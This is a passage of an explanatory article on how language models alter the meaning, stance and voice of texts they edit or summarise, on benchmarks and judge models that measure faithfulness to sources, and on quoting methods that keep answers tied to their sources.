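Rosenbaum believes that some of the false quotations in his book were real until a model altered them while polishing his chapters. Editing carries a risk that summarising doesn't, because an edited text usually replaces the original, while a summary leaves it in the file for someone to check. If the resident has a chatbot tidy the note about the bypass before sending it, the council never sees what the resident first wrote.

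In recent tests, models changed people's texts far more than the writers did when revising their own work. The edited prose was more formal and less personal, and some of it reached a different conclusion. Over a long series of edits, three leading models damaged about a quarter of the content on average. But models changed little when simply asked to correct the grammar, and most could restructure Python code repeatedly with almost no loss.

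### Essays that stopped taking sides

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write unaided and 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people had the model write less than 40% of their essay, if any, and the other 27 relied on it heavily.

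GPT-4o then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote unaided. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in every 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 in every 100 heavily assisted ones would be.

The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. But they were about as satisfied with the result as the people who had written alone, so a writer's satisfaction is not evidence that the text still expresses the writer's view.

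The model may not have caused the whole shift. Participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. GPT-4o mini was also a small model, and already old when the paper came out.

On average, participants who used the model less wrote essays similar to those written without it, but a claim could still soften during editing. One participant showed the model a draft containing "money is not needed for happiness" and asked for help with clarity. After two rounds of suggestions, the final essay read "money is not strictly necessary for happiness".

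### The same drafts, revised by students and by models

To see how writers revise without a model, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. University students had argued for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three are small, cheap models, so the results may not hold for the best models of 2025, let alone those of December 2026.

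The researchers gave each model five instructions: general revision, minimal edits, grammar, completion (writing the rest of the essay from its first paragraph) and expansion.

To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used an embedding model to turn every draft and revision into a vector, as a search system does. They then reduced each vector to two numbers, plotted each text as a point on a map, and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were longer, ran nearly parallel, and ended in a part of the map that contained no student essays.

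One student concluded that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Asked to revise for grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready". The edit reversed the comparison and removed "perhaps". It also made the sentence illogical, because greater benefits would be a reason to go ahead. Haiku then added something the student hadn't written, that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

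Abdulhai and colleagues say that model edits often change a text's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count. The distance an edit moves a text's embedding can't replace that count, because an embedding reflects topic, vocabulary and style as well as the position a text takes. Deleting "perhaps" makes a claim more certain but may hardly move the embedding, while adding a paragraph about insurance could move it a long way without changing the conclusion.

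The wording of the instructions also calls for a milder reading of the results. These are the shifts for GPT-5 mini when it worked without the expert's comments:

| Label | What the prompt asked for | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar | 0.051 |
| Minimal edits | Rewrite the essay at a similar word count | 0.240 |
| Expansion | Expand on the ideas with more detail and depth | 0.361 |

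The "minimal" prompt asked for a rewrite, so the large shift that followed doesn't show that models ignore requests for light editing. When the model was asked only to fix the grammar, the shift was about a fifth as large.

Grammar edits changed the text more when the model also had the expert's comments. GPT-5 mini's shift for grammar edits, measured with another embedding model, rose from 0.013 without the comments to 0.042 with them. The comments dealt with claims and evidence as well as word choice, so the model received advice on improving the argument along with an instruction to correct the grammar.

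When making general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models also used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. In the money essays, people who relied on the model cited statistics and experts more often, while unaided writers drew more on their own experience.

### Asking a model to keep the author's voice

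van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, tested three much stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rewrote 300 true first-person stories, which came from Reddit, oral histories and other collections and averaged 244 words. Each model handled each story three times, with a request to improve it while preserving its meaning, a request simply to rewrite it, and a request to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

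A program then measured 13 markers of style. After the plain request for improvement, each marker moved in the same direction with all three models. The table gives the average change for some of the markers.

| Marker | Change |
|---|---|
| Contractions, such as "can't" | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8% |
| Average word length | +9% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% |
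| Commas | +67% |
| Dashes | +326% |

Dashes were rare to begin with, but the share of stories containing at least one rose from 26% to 72%.

To combine markers with different units, van Nuenen used a standard effect size:

$$d=\frac{\text{average after rewriting}-\text{average before}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

For most of the markers, a *d* of 1 means that rewriting moved the average story by about as much as stories typically differ from the average. The mean absolute *d* across markers and models was 1.11 for the request to improve and 1.16 for the request to rewrite, so the word "improve" didn't cause the shift. Asking the models to preserve the voice lowered the mean to 0.76, which is 32% below the figure for the request to improve.

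The choice of model made a bigger difference than the prompt. GPT-5.4 scored 0.60 when the prompt didn't mention voice, while Claude and Gemini scored 0.93 and 0.97 even when prompted to preserve it.

The request did more to limit what models add than what they remove. It reduced the growth in word length and emotional vocabulary by roughly 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. GPT-5.4 and Claude overcorrected contractions and sentence length, so the rewritten stories had slightly more contractions than the originals. In all other cases, the markers still shifted towards something like the default assistant voice.

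Some edits change only the tone. GPT-5.4 turned "I can't stop crying" into "I cannot stop crying", which is just as true but sounds calmer. Other edits add feelings the writer never mentioned, which in a true story are invented details even if they fit the story. One writer saw that a stranger in an online group had changed their name to "disgusting trash", felt worried and sent a message. Claude, told to preserve the voice, added "Something inside me shifted" and described the writer's happiness afterwards as "Not proud, not accomplished". The writer had reported worry and then pure happiness, and had not mentioned pride.

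Van Nuenen nevertheless concludes that the rewrites changed form more than content. The average similarity between original and rewrite was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for unrelated stories. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model for their main map and concluded that meaning had changed. The two results are compatible because a rewrite can be much more similar to its original than to any other text and still differ from it more than the author's own revision would. Neither measurement shows whether a rewrite kept a particular qualification, such as an "only if".

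Van Nuenen's other counts give some reason to think the edits changed the content. Causal words and phrases, such as "because" and "as a result", became rarer, even when the prompt asked for the author's voice. Phrases like "looking back" became more common. Readers of the edited version may learn less about why the narrator did something and more about what the narrator supposedly understood later.

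The original writer also becomes harder to recognise. Van Nuenen had a program compare each rewrite with all 300 originals and pick the closest in style. After the plain request for improvement, it picked the right original for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. Older letters in the resident's own style would be little help to the council in checking whether the resident wrote an edited letter. Readers may not notice the same changes as a program, and van Nuenen didn't test which ones they notice.

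### Twenty edits that should cancel out

These experiments cover a single round of editing, but at work people may give a model the same document many times without reading it through in between. Laban, Schnabel and Neville, researchers at Microsoft, built a test called DELEGATE-52 for this situation and reported the results in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026).

Checking edits normally requires a correct version of every edited document, which is expensive to produce. The researchers avoided this by pairing each edit with another that undoes it. One of their documents is the accounts ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, and the test proceeds like this:

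1. The model splits the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, with no record of the previous one, the model merges the files back into a single ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original. A perfect editor would have restored the same content, so any loss counts as damage.
4. The restored ledger, with whatever errors it now contains, goes into another pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back.

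Ten pairs make 20 interactions. The program compares content, not appearance. In a recipe, it accepts 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g but deducts points if 200 g has become 800 g. The full test has 310 sets of documents from 52 fields, including genealogy, music notation and crystallography. Each prompt also contains related documents that the task doesn't require, as search results might.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows the scores of six, where 100 would mean an undamaged document.

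| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost 25% on average. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 were level after one pair of edits but 16 points apart after ten, so a short trial would have been a poor guide to the rest of the ranking.

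#### What survived and what didn't

Python code was almost undamaged after 20 interactions, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98, far more than in any other field. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did worse with everyday language, such as recipes and fiction, than with code. Laban and colleagues link this to training, which works best where a program can check the answer.

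Weaker models did most of their damage by deleting items, while the leading models mostly kept the items but introduced errors into them. These errors are probably harder to spot than deletions. An accountant may notice that a month is missing from a ledger but overlook one wrong payment among hundreds.

Giving four OpenAI models tools to read files, write files and run code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The tasks required judgement about what the text meant, and the models often wrote out the new files themselves instead of using code, even though a short program can move entries from one file to another without mistyping any. The models also had to read two to five times as much text when they worked with tools.

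Longer prompts also lowered scores in the main test. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing irrelevant documents from the prompt raised its overall score by only 0.4 points after the first pair of edits, but by 6.3 points, from 71.5 to 77.8, after 20 interactions. A few irrelevant search results may therefore seem harmless in a short test of a RAG system that edits files, but cause damage over a longer series of edits.

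#### How far the result carries

The scores could be too high, because a model that carries out only part of an edit has less to undo. When GPT-5.4 reviewed a sample of the steps, it classed about one in six as partly done. In other ways the test is harder than ordinary use. Many of its edits reorganise an entire document, nobody corrects a mistake before the next edit begins, and the model can't ask questions.

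DELEGATE-52 uses only reversible edits, so it also leaves out the kind of polishing the resident would want. A model that has been told to "make this letter sound better" can't be expected to restore the old letter when told to undo the change. The test is good evidence about what happens to facts and figures in working documents, but only indirect evidence about what happens to someone's prose.

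After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19% to 34%. Microsoft cautions that the tool experiment used a simplified program, and maintains that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and gives no measurements to support the claim. *DocOps* (2026), a later test of agents that edit documents in their original file formats, still found that performance fell sharply when tasks had more steps or when the agents had to preserve a document's structure.

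Newer models have probably narrowed the gap. The score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, and the versions tested came out 16 months apart. The 25% loss describes the leading models of early 2026 and would be misleading as a rate for models released since.

### Steady wear or sudden breakage?

A small loss at every step can add up to a large one. If each edit keeps a share *r* of what it receives, the share left after *n* edits is *r* to the power of *n*. With 98.5% kept each time,

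$$0.985^{20}\approx 0.74$$

This is very close to what the three leading models had left, which could suggest that a document loses about 1.5% with every edit. If it did, a user could measure the loss over the first few edits and predict the rest.

In individual runs, by contrast, the document came back almost perfect after many pairs of edits and lost 10 points or more at once after a few. Those large drops account for about 80% of the total damage. GPT-5.4 had at least one in 55% of its runs. A group of documents can average 75% even if none of them is at 75%, for example when half are intact and the rest have lost half their content.

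Good early edits are therefore only weak evidence that later edits will be good. Of GPT-5.4's runs with no large drop in the first ten interactions, about 22% had one in the next ten, calculated from the published figures. Spot checks on the early edits would have missed these later drops.

The formula also fails over longer runs. Laban and colleagues extended some runs to 100 interactions, and GPT-5.4 had 72.9% of the content left after the first 20. At the same rate of loss, it would have finished with 0.729 to the power of 5, or about 21%, but it finished with 58.7%. The losses continued but slowed, possibly because the parts a model handles badly break early and the remainder is sturdier. The longer runs also repeated the same few edits, which may have contributed to the slowdown.

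#### Rewriting a rewrite

Paraphrase and translation can form chains too. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), documents pass through several languages and back into the original one, sometimes with a different model at each step, and information becomes distorted on the way. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) covers repeated translation and also repeated rephrasing, with an instruction each time to preserve all of the original meaning. It writes one step of rephrasing in roughly this form:

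$$s^{(t+1)}\sim T\big(\,\cdot\mid s^{(t)}\big)$$

Here *s* is the text, *t* counts the versions, and *T* stands for the model with its prompt. The formula means that the next version depends only on the current one. The third rewrite, for example, can preserve only the meaning that remains in the second.

Repeated rewriting may affect style and content differently. In van Nuenen's test, models changed informal Reddit stories more than written recollections that were already close to the models' usual style. A second rewrite may therefore change the style less than the first did, because less of the author's style remains. But each rewrite can still lose content, and a condition dropped at any point is unlikely to return.

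Suppose the resident's note goes through three rewrites:

- "I would vote for the bypass as long as the allotments stay."
- "I would vote for the bypass, and I want the allotments to stay."
- "I support the bypass and value the allotments."

Replacing "as long as" with "and I want" changes only a few words, but it turns the resident's condition into a separate wish. The last sentence is a reasonable paraphrase of the one before it, so a council employee who compared only those two would probably approve it. The employee would have to check the resident's own note to see that the vote depended on the allotments.

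## How is faithfulness measured, and how reliable are the measurements?

An employee can check one summary against the resident's note in a minute. To do this for thousands of answers, or to compare models, researchers need a program, usually another language model.

The most common score measures how much of an answer the source supports. It can detect an invented fact, but it is poor at detecting when an answer leaves out a condition stated in the source. The scoring models' judgments also differ from human judgments often enough that a gap of a few points on a leaderboard may not reflect a real difference in faithfulness.

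### Counting supported claims

In the standard method, a language model first splits the answer into short claims. A second program then decides whether the source supports each one. This can be an entailment model, which researchers have trained to judge whether one text follows from another, or a general language model with instructions to act as a judge. The score is

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{claims in the answer that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

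RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for testing RAG systems, uses a score of this kind.

In the bypass note, the resident wrote that they would vote for the bypass only if the allotments stayed, and that they hadn't read the traffic study. Suppose a model summarizes the note as "She supports the bypass because of the traffic study."

| Claim | If the judge ignores the missing condition | If the judge counts it as an error |
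|---|---|---|
| She supports the bypass | Supported | Not supported |
| The traffic study is her reason | Not supported | Not supported |
| Score | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0/2 = 0 |

Either verdict on the first claim is defensible, so the same sentence can be judged half right or entirely wrong, depending on how the judge treats conditions.

The score also depends on how the program splits the sentence into claims. The program could add a claim that the resident has read the study, which would lower the more generous score to 1/3. The note doesn't give the resident's sex either, so "she" could count as a fourth claim and lower the score to 1/4.

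### Why omissions escape

The answer "The resident has not read the traffic study" gets a perfect score even from a strict judge, although it leaves out the vote. The formula covers only what is in the answer, so an omission can't lower the score. An omission may even raise the score, because a model that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to get one wrong.

A second score can measure what is missing:

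$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{relevant points in the source that the answer conveys}}{\text{all relevant points in the source}}$$

The note makes three points: the vote, the condition and the unread study. "The resident would vote for the bypass" conveys one of them, so its coverage is 1/3. RAGBench, a benchmark that Itai and colleagues describe, has separate scores for completeness and "adherence", its term for faithfulness.

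But someone has to decide which points are relevant, and a simple count gives them all the same weight. A summary scores 2/3 whether it drops the unread study or the condition, though only dropping the condition could mislead the council about the vote.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different safeguard. Its judges fail any response that evades the user's request, even if the source supports every word. In one example, the user asks why a company's revenue fell, and the response says only that the company "faced challenges in Q3". This rule stops models from scoring well with vague answers. It probably wouldn't catch "The resident would vote for the bypass", because that response answers the council's question directly and sounds complete.

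### The main benchmarks and their scores

The RAGTruth dataset separates conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and divides each group into evident and subtle errors. For the bypass note, "The resident opposes the bypass whatever happens to the allotments" would be an evident conflict, and "The resident supports the bypass" a subtle one. Adding that the resident worries about house prices would be an evident baseless addition, and "The resident has not had time to read the study" a subtle one. According to Itai and colleagues, RAGTruth shows how hard it is to detect the subtle errors, which remain plausible.

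FACTS Grounding tests longer answers. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced it with 1,719 examples, each containing a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as law, medicine and finance. In the second version, from December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge every response, and the final score is the average of their results.

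A single unsupported claim fails the whole response, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that 30% of the claims were wrong. If a model got each claim right 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, an answer with 15 claims would pass only about 74% of the time:

$$0.98^{15}\approx 0.74$$

Cheng and colleagues reported these scores, among others:

| Model | FACTS Grounding score, December 2025 |
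|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average over the project's four tests of factual accuracy, which also cover images, web search and learned knowledge, but it scored five points lower than its predecessor on this one. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5. By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). All of these models are well behind the leading ones of December 2026.

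Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs a leaderboard with a simpler task. Each model summarises a set of articles that Vectara keeps private, and a detection program called HHEM scores every summary from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, the usual term for unsupported content. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reproduces results from May 2026, including hallucination rates of 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The list is second-hand, and for a few models it uses the score of an older version.

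The two leaderboards use different texts, tasks and scoring programs, so their results do not show that models are about three times as faithful when they summarise articles as when they answer requests about documents.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents FaithJudge, a model judge that draws on examples of errors people have marked, as a possible improvement on such detectors. Its leaderboard covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries.

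### Citations the model didn't need

All these scores compare an answer with a source, so they can't show whether the model used the source to produce the answer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany and the search returns a page that names Berlin. The model could answer from learned knowledge and then cite the page because it agrees. The citation would be correct, even though the model would have written "Berlin" without the page.

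*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for citations of this kind. The test used Command-R+, a model Cohere trained specifically for RAG, and questions people asked about facts on Wikipedia.

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites the passages that support each phrase. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it writes "Carl Weathers" and cites two of them.
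2. The researchers paste the words "Carl Weathers" onto the end of an unrelated passage, such as one about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and add it to the prompt.
3. The model answers again. If it now cites the Nixon passage for "Carl Weathers", it has cited a text that contains the name but no information about the film.

The model cited the doctored passage in 12% of 936 cases. Wallat and colleagues also pasted phrases into passages that were already in the prompt. The citation rate was 57% for passages that the model had identified as relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

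The paper concludes that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which overstates the result. The 57% is the share of doctored passages that the model cited, and nobody doctors the passages in ordinary use. The passages the model had first cited were also still in the prompt, so it may have taken the answer from them and then added a needless citation to another passage with the same words. The test is good evidence that Command-R+ cites partly by matching words, but weaker evidence that its answers came from learned knowledge.

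A passage about *Rocky* that ends in "Carl Weathers" might also count as some support. To check this, the researchers gave the model only the doctored passage. The model produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had passages it had originally cited. So most of the doctored passages weren't enough to answer the question, although the model's wording was unstable, since it repeated the original phrase less than half the time even with passages it had originally cited.

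A more direct test is to change the fact in the cited passage and see whether the answer changes, as one could with the resident's vote. Wallat and colleagues list this as a requirement for a faithful citation but don't test it. They point out that a model might respond to the change by switching to other evidence or to its learned knowledge, and that current methods can't reliably show which it did.

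### The same accuracy with less support

Technical changes to a RAG system can weaken the link between answer and source without changing how often the answers are right. One such change is rounding the numbers in the cache to save space. As a model reads a passage, it computes sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which it uses again when it writes. A system can store these numbers so that the model doesn't have to process the same passage for every question. Developers can round each number from 16 bits to 8, or to 4, which leaves only 16 possible values.

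*Faithfulness Is Not Free* (Asad, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of rounding the cache on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The test used 300 questions from each of two collections, RGB and HotpotQA, with one, three or five passages supplied per question. Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference. Rounding to 4 bits made the cache about 3.6 times smaller, but on RGB it turned 133 right answers into wrong ones and only 10 wrong answers into right ones.

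A developer who checked accuracy would notice that loss. The researchers then examined the remaining cases, in which the answer was right both times or wrong both times. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the passages supported each answer.

| Collection | Support lost after 4-bit rounding | Support gained |
|---|---|---|
| RGB | 231 | 24 |
| HotpotQA | 173 | 31 |

Asad and colleagues report that over 90% of the changes in faithfulness were for the worse. This is true of RGB, where 231 of the 255 changes were losses, but the share on HotpotQA was 85%. These percentages cover only the answers whose faithfulness changed. Based on the published counts, about 31% of all RGB answers with unchanged accuracy lost their support, as did about 23% of those from HotpotQA. Some of these answers had been wrong from the start.

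An answer can stay correct while losing its support in at least two ways. Rounding may have distorted the passages so much that the model relied on learned knowledge instead. Or the model may have kept the right name but added unsupported details, which the accuracy check would miss because it only looked for the expected answer somewhere in the text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

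The judge's verdicts matched hand-checked labels 92% of the time on RGB and 76% on HotpotQA. Random mistakes would have produced roughly as many gains as losses, so they are unlikely to explain such lopsided results. Larger models may cope better with a rounded cache, but Asad and colleagues did not test any.

### How well do judges agree with people?

Even a 92% agreement rate can mislead when most answers are faithful. Cheng and colleagues compared the verdicts of possible judges for FACTS Grounding with human ratings of 320 responses, of which people had passed 252 and failed 68. The table shows the results for the two judges they chose, calculated from the published precision and recall.

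| Judge | Unfaithful responses caught (of 68) | Faithful responses wrongly failed (of 252) | Overall agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 72% |

A program that passed every response as faithful would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either judge, but it would have caught no errors. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose their judges by macro-F1, a score that weights faithful and unfaithful responses equally. The best judge scored 65.3 out of 100, and the program that passes everything would score about 44.

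The judges' mistakes also affect the benchmark's overall scores. People passed 79% of the 320 responses, while the two judges passed an average of 70%. If the judges are equally strict on the leaderboard, its scores are several points too low. The ranking could still be right if they make the same mistakes with every model, but they may not, because models tend to rate their own writing more highly and both judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, are on the leaderboard themselves. Using judges from two companies reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

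False alarms and missed errors have different consequences. If a council uses a judge to screen summaries of letters, an employee can resolve a false alarm by spending a minute with the original, but a missed error may reach the planning committee. Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025) note in *Generate but Verify* that many RAG applications use such judgements to decide when to fall back on another response, without any consistent way of evaluating the judgements. They propose versions of precision and recall for doing so.

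#### Damaged documents that look fine

Laban and colleagues tested whether a general measure could replace the scoring programs they had written for each field in DELEGATE-52, their benchmark of repeated edits. They had GPT-5.4 judge how closely 9,851 edited documents from the benchmark matched the originals in meaning.

The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.634, where 1 would mean that they ranked the documents in the same order. Many of the documents were easy to judge, however, because whole sections were missing. Among those within 20% of the original's length, the correlation fell to 0.474. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common:

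$$0.474^2\approx 0.22$$

This is why Laban and colleagues state that general measures captured at most 25% of the variance in their scores. That figure applies to the harder documents, and the share for the full set was about 40%. Simple comparisons of characters or words cost nothing to run and reached a correlation of about 0.40 on the harder documents, not far below GPT-5.4's.

GPT-5.4 tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they still looked like the originals. A judge with that bias would be poorly suited to checking the bypass note, which looks much the same without "only if the allotments stay".

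This comparison was with scoring programs, though, not people. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their programs miss any kind of damage they weren't written to detect, so some of the disagreement may come from the programs' errors rather than GPT-5.4's.

Automatic measures also disagree with each other. Asad and colleagues scored the RGB answers with both an open version of Vectara's detector and an entailment model, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.44. A developer could reach different conclusions about the same system depending on which measure they used.

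### Scoring a report of someone's views

The people who wrote requests for FACTS Grounding were told to avoid questions about tone or the author's intent. This suits a test that needs clear answers but excludes much of what a council wants to know about a letter.

The council could still score a good deal from the text alone. As the results of Ross and colleagues suggest, an employee could test each summary with questions that the note answers. The employee would mark in advance the ones that might affect a decision, such as "Would the resident vote for the bypass if the allotments went?" A summary would fail if it led a reader to the wrong answer to any marked question, however many of its claims the note supported. Both "She supports the bypass because of the traffic study" and the shorter "The resident would vote for the bypass" would fail.

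Other cases can't be settled from the text. Suppose the council plans to move the allotments to a field across the river, and a model reports that the resident would vote for the bypass "if the town keeps its allotments". Some readers would accept this as a paraphrase, while others would object that "stay" in the resident's note means staying where they are. A better judge wouldn't help, because the note fits both readings. Only the resident can say which was meant, and may never have thought about a move.

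None of the benchmarks described here had the person who wrote the source score the answers. A test could show authors several reports of their own text, some by people and some by models, without saying which was which. Authors would need to judge separately whether each report gives what they meant at the time and whether they still hold that view. Otherwise, a resident who wrote in support of a bypass but has since turned against it might mark an accurate report as wrong.

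Authors aren't perfect judges either. They may prefer a version that makes them sound more reasonable, and people who let a model write much of their essay were about as satisfied with it as people who wrote alone. Researchers could test this by planting an error, such as a missing condition, in some reports and counting how many authors notice. They could also repeat the questions two weeks later, as Park and colleagues did with their survey. If a resident accepts "keeps its allotments" at first but rejects it later, that item shouldn't count against the model.

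## What keeps a model closer to its sources?

An author's review catches errors only after a model has made them, and few councils could arrange one for every letter. Developers can try to prevent errors by changing the prompt, the way the model picks each word, or the model itself. They can also check an answer before anyone reads it.

Having software copy quotations straight from the source guarantees that their wording is exact. The other remedies offer no guarantee, and how much they reduce errors varies widely between models. Researchers have tested many of these remedies on altered facts, such as a swapped name, and a model that does better on those tests will also follow a false document more closely.

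### Asking in the prompt

The easiest remedy is a better instruction. For documents of more than 20,000 tokens, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises developers to have the model copy out relevant quotations before it starts its task. Anthropic's *Cite your sources* gives a prompt that tells the model to list short, numbered quotations, or write "No relevant quotes", and then refer to them by number in its answer.

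Having the model list relevant quotations before it answers probably helps because the quotations become part of the text it is continuing. If it has just copied "but only if the allotments stay", those words come right before its answer instead of thousands of tokens earlier. The list makes the output longer, though, and the model can still miscopy a quotation or leave out the one that matters.

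Anthropic also recommends telling the model that it may say "I don't know". For a person's notes, "The notes don't cover this" is safer, because a reader could take "I don't know" for the resident's own uncertainty. Even with this permission, a model may still answer when it should decline. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) told three small open models to write "No answer" when a passage wasn't sufficient. The published precision and recall imply that the models still answered roughly 40% to 60% of the questions that the passage couldn't answer. Stronger prompting can also make a model decline too often. Lai and Huang found that a prompt to check the passage made GPT-5.1 decline many questions that it could have answered.

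Another option is to present the passage as a person's statement and ask what that person thinks, so the model no longer has to treat the passage as true. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combined this with an instruction to follow the text and tested it on passages with altered facts. The share of answers that followed the passage rose from 24.0% to 58.0% for Qwen2-7B and from 39.3% to 60.3% for Mistral 7B, but fell from 35.8% to 32.7% for Llama 3 8B. Attribution suits a letter better than an encyclopedia, since a letter is already someone's statement.

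### Letting software do the quoting

Models often misquote when they write quotations themselves. Signé and colleagues had their three models put quotations in square brackets. The researchers then searched the source for each one. On average, 64% of Mistral Nemo's quotations were exact, 84% of Llama 3.1 8B's and 87% of Qwen3-4B's. In one case, the passage described a test "open to anyone irrespective of experience", and the model quoted it as "anyone in the general public".

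Their remedy is a program that, once the model opens a bracket, gives zero probability to every token that wouldn't continue an exact passage from the source. If the model has copied "only if the" from the resident's note, it can only continue with "allotments" or close the bracket. This raised the share of exact quotations to between 98.5% and 100%. The few failures seem to have occurred when the model wrote the bracket and the next letter as a single token, which didn't trigger the restriction. The average time per answer roughly doubled, from about 1.4 seconds to 2.9, and exceeded six seconds on the collection with the longest documents.

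Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, describes a simpler method that works with any model:

1. A program splits the source into short passages and gives each one a unique label.
2. The model writes its answer and includes a label wherever it wants a quotation.
3. The program discards any quoted text that the model wrote, looks up the label and inserts the stored passage. If the label doesn't exist, the program rejects the quotation.

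The inserted passages appear on a blue background, so readers can tell them from the model's own prose. Yeung, who works for a company that designs medical devices, tested this method with GPT-4 on 60 questions. Every quotation was exact, as the method ensures. The rate of unsupported content in the surrounding prose fell from 12% to 2%, but that is a difference of only about six answers.

Anthropic has built a similar feature into its API. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, software splits each document into sentences, Claude identifies those that support a claim, and the software returns their text. Anthropic (2025) reports that Endex, a financial company, reduced "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10% to 0% with the feature. That figure combines hallucinated sources with formatting problems, so it doesn't show how many quotations had been wrong.

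The software can return only the text it has, so it can't cite a scanned letter that has no machine-readable text. Someone would have to transcribe a handwritten letter first, and any error in the transcription would then appear as an exact quotation.

#### Exact words, wrong impression

"I would vote for the bypass" is an exact quotation from the resident's note. Signé's program would allow it, because the model can close the bracket after any word. In *Deterministic Quoting*, a short comment on Yeung's method, Willison points out that a model can still pick misleading quotations. The software guarantees where the quoted words came from, but the model still chooses which words to quote and what to write around them.

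Quoting whole sentences solves this problem because the resident put the condition in the same sentence as the vote. It wouldn't help if the resident had written, "I would vote for the bypass. The allotments have to stay, though." Anthropic lets developers define their own units, so a council could make each short letter a single unit and always show it whole. Readers would have more to read, and even a whole letter can mislead if a later one retracts it.

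Quoting sources exactly keeps the wording genuine, but choosing the right passage is still difficult. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a system that answers questions about research papers only with exact extracts. They compared its choices with passages that researchers had highlighted, using a score that penalises both missing and unnecessary words. The best of four language models scored 48.7 out of 100, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 53.6. Some of the shortfall may reflect the annotators' judgement, since they reduced one text of 4,700 characters to a single sentence but kept three quarters of another.

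Restricting the model to exact copying didn't much improve its choice of what to quote in Signé's tests either. Qwen3-4B quoted exactly the expected words 32.8% of the time when it wrote freely and 32.6% when it was restricted.

### Adjusting the choice of words

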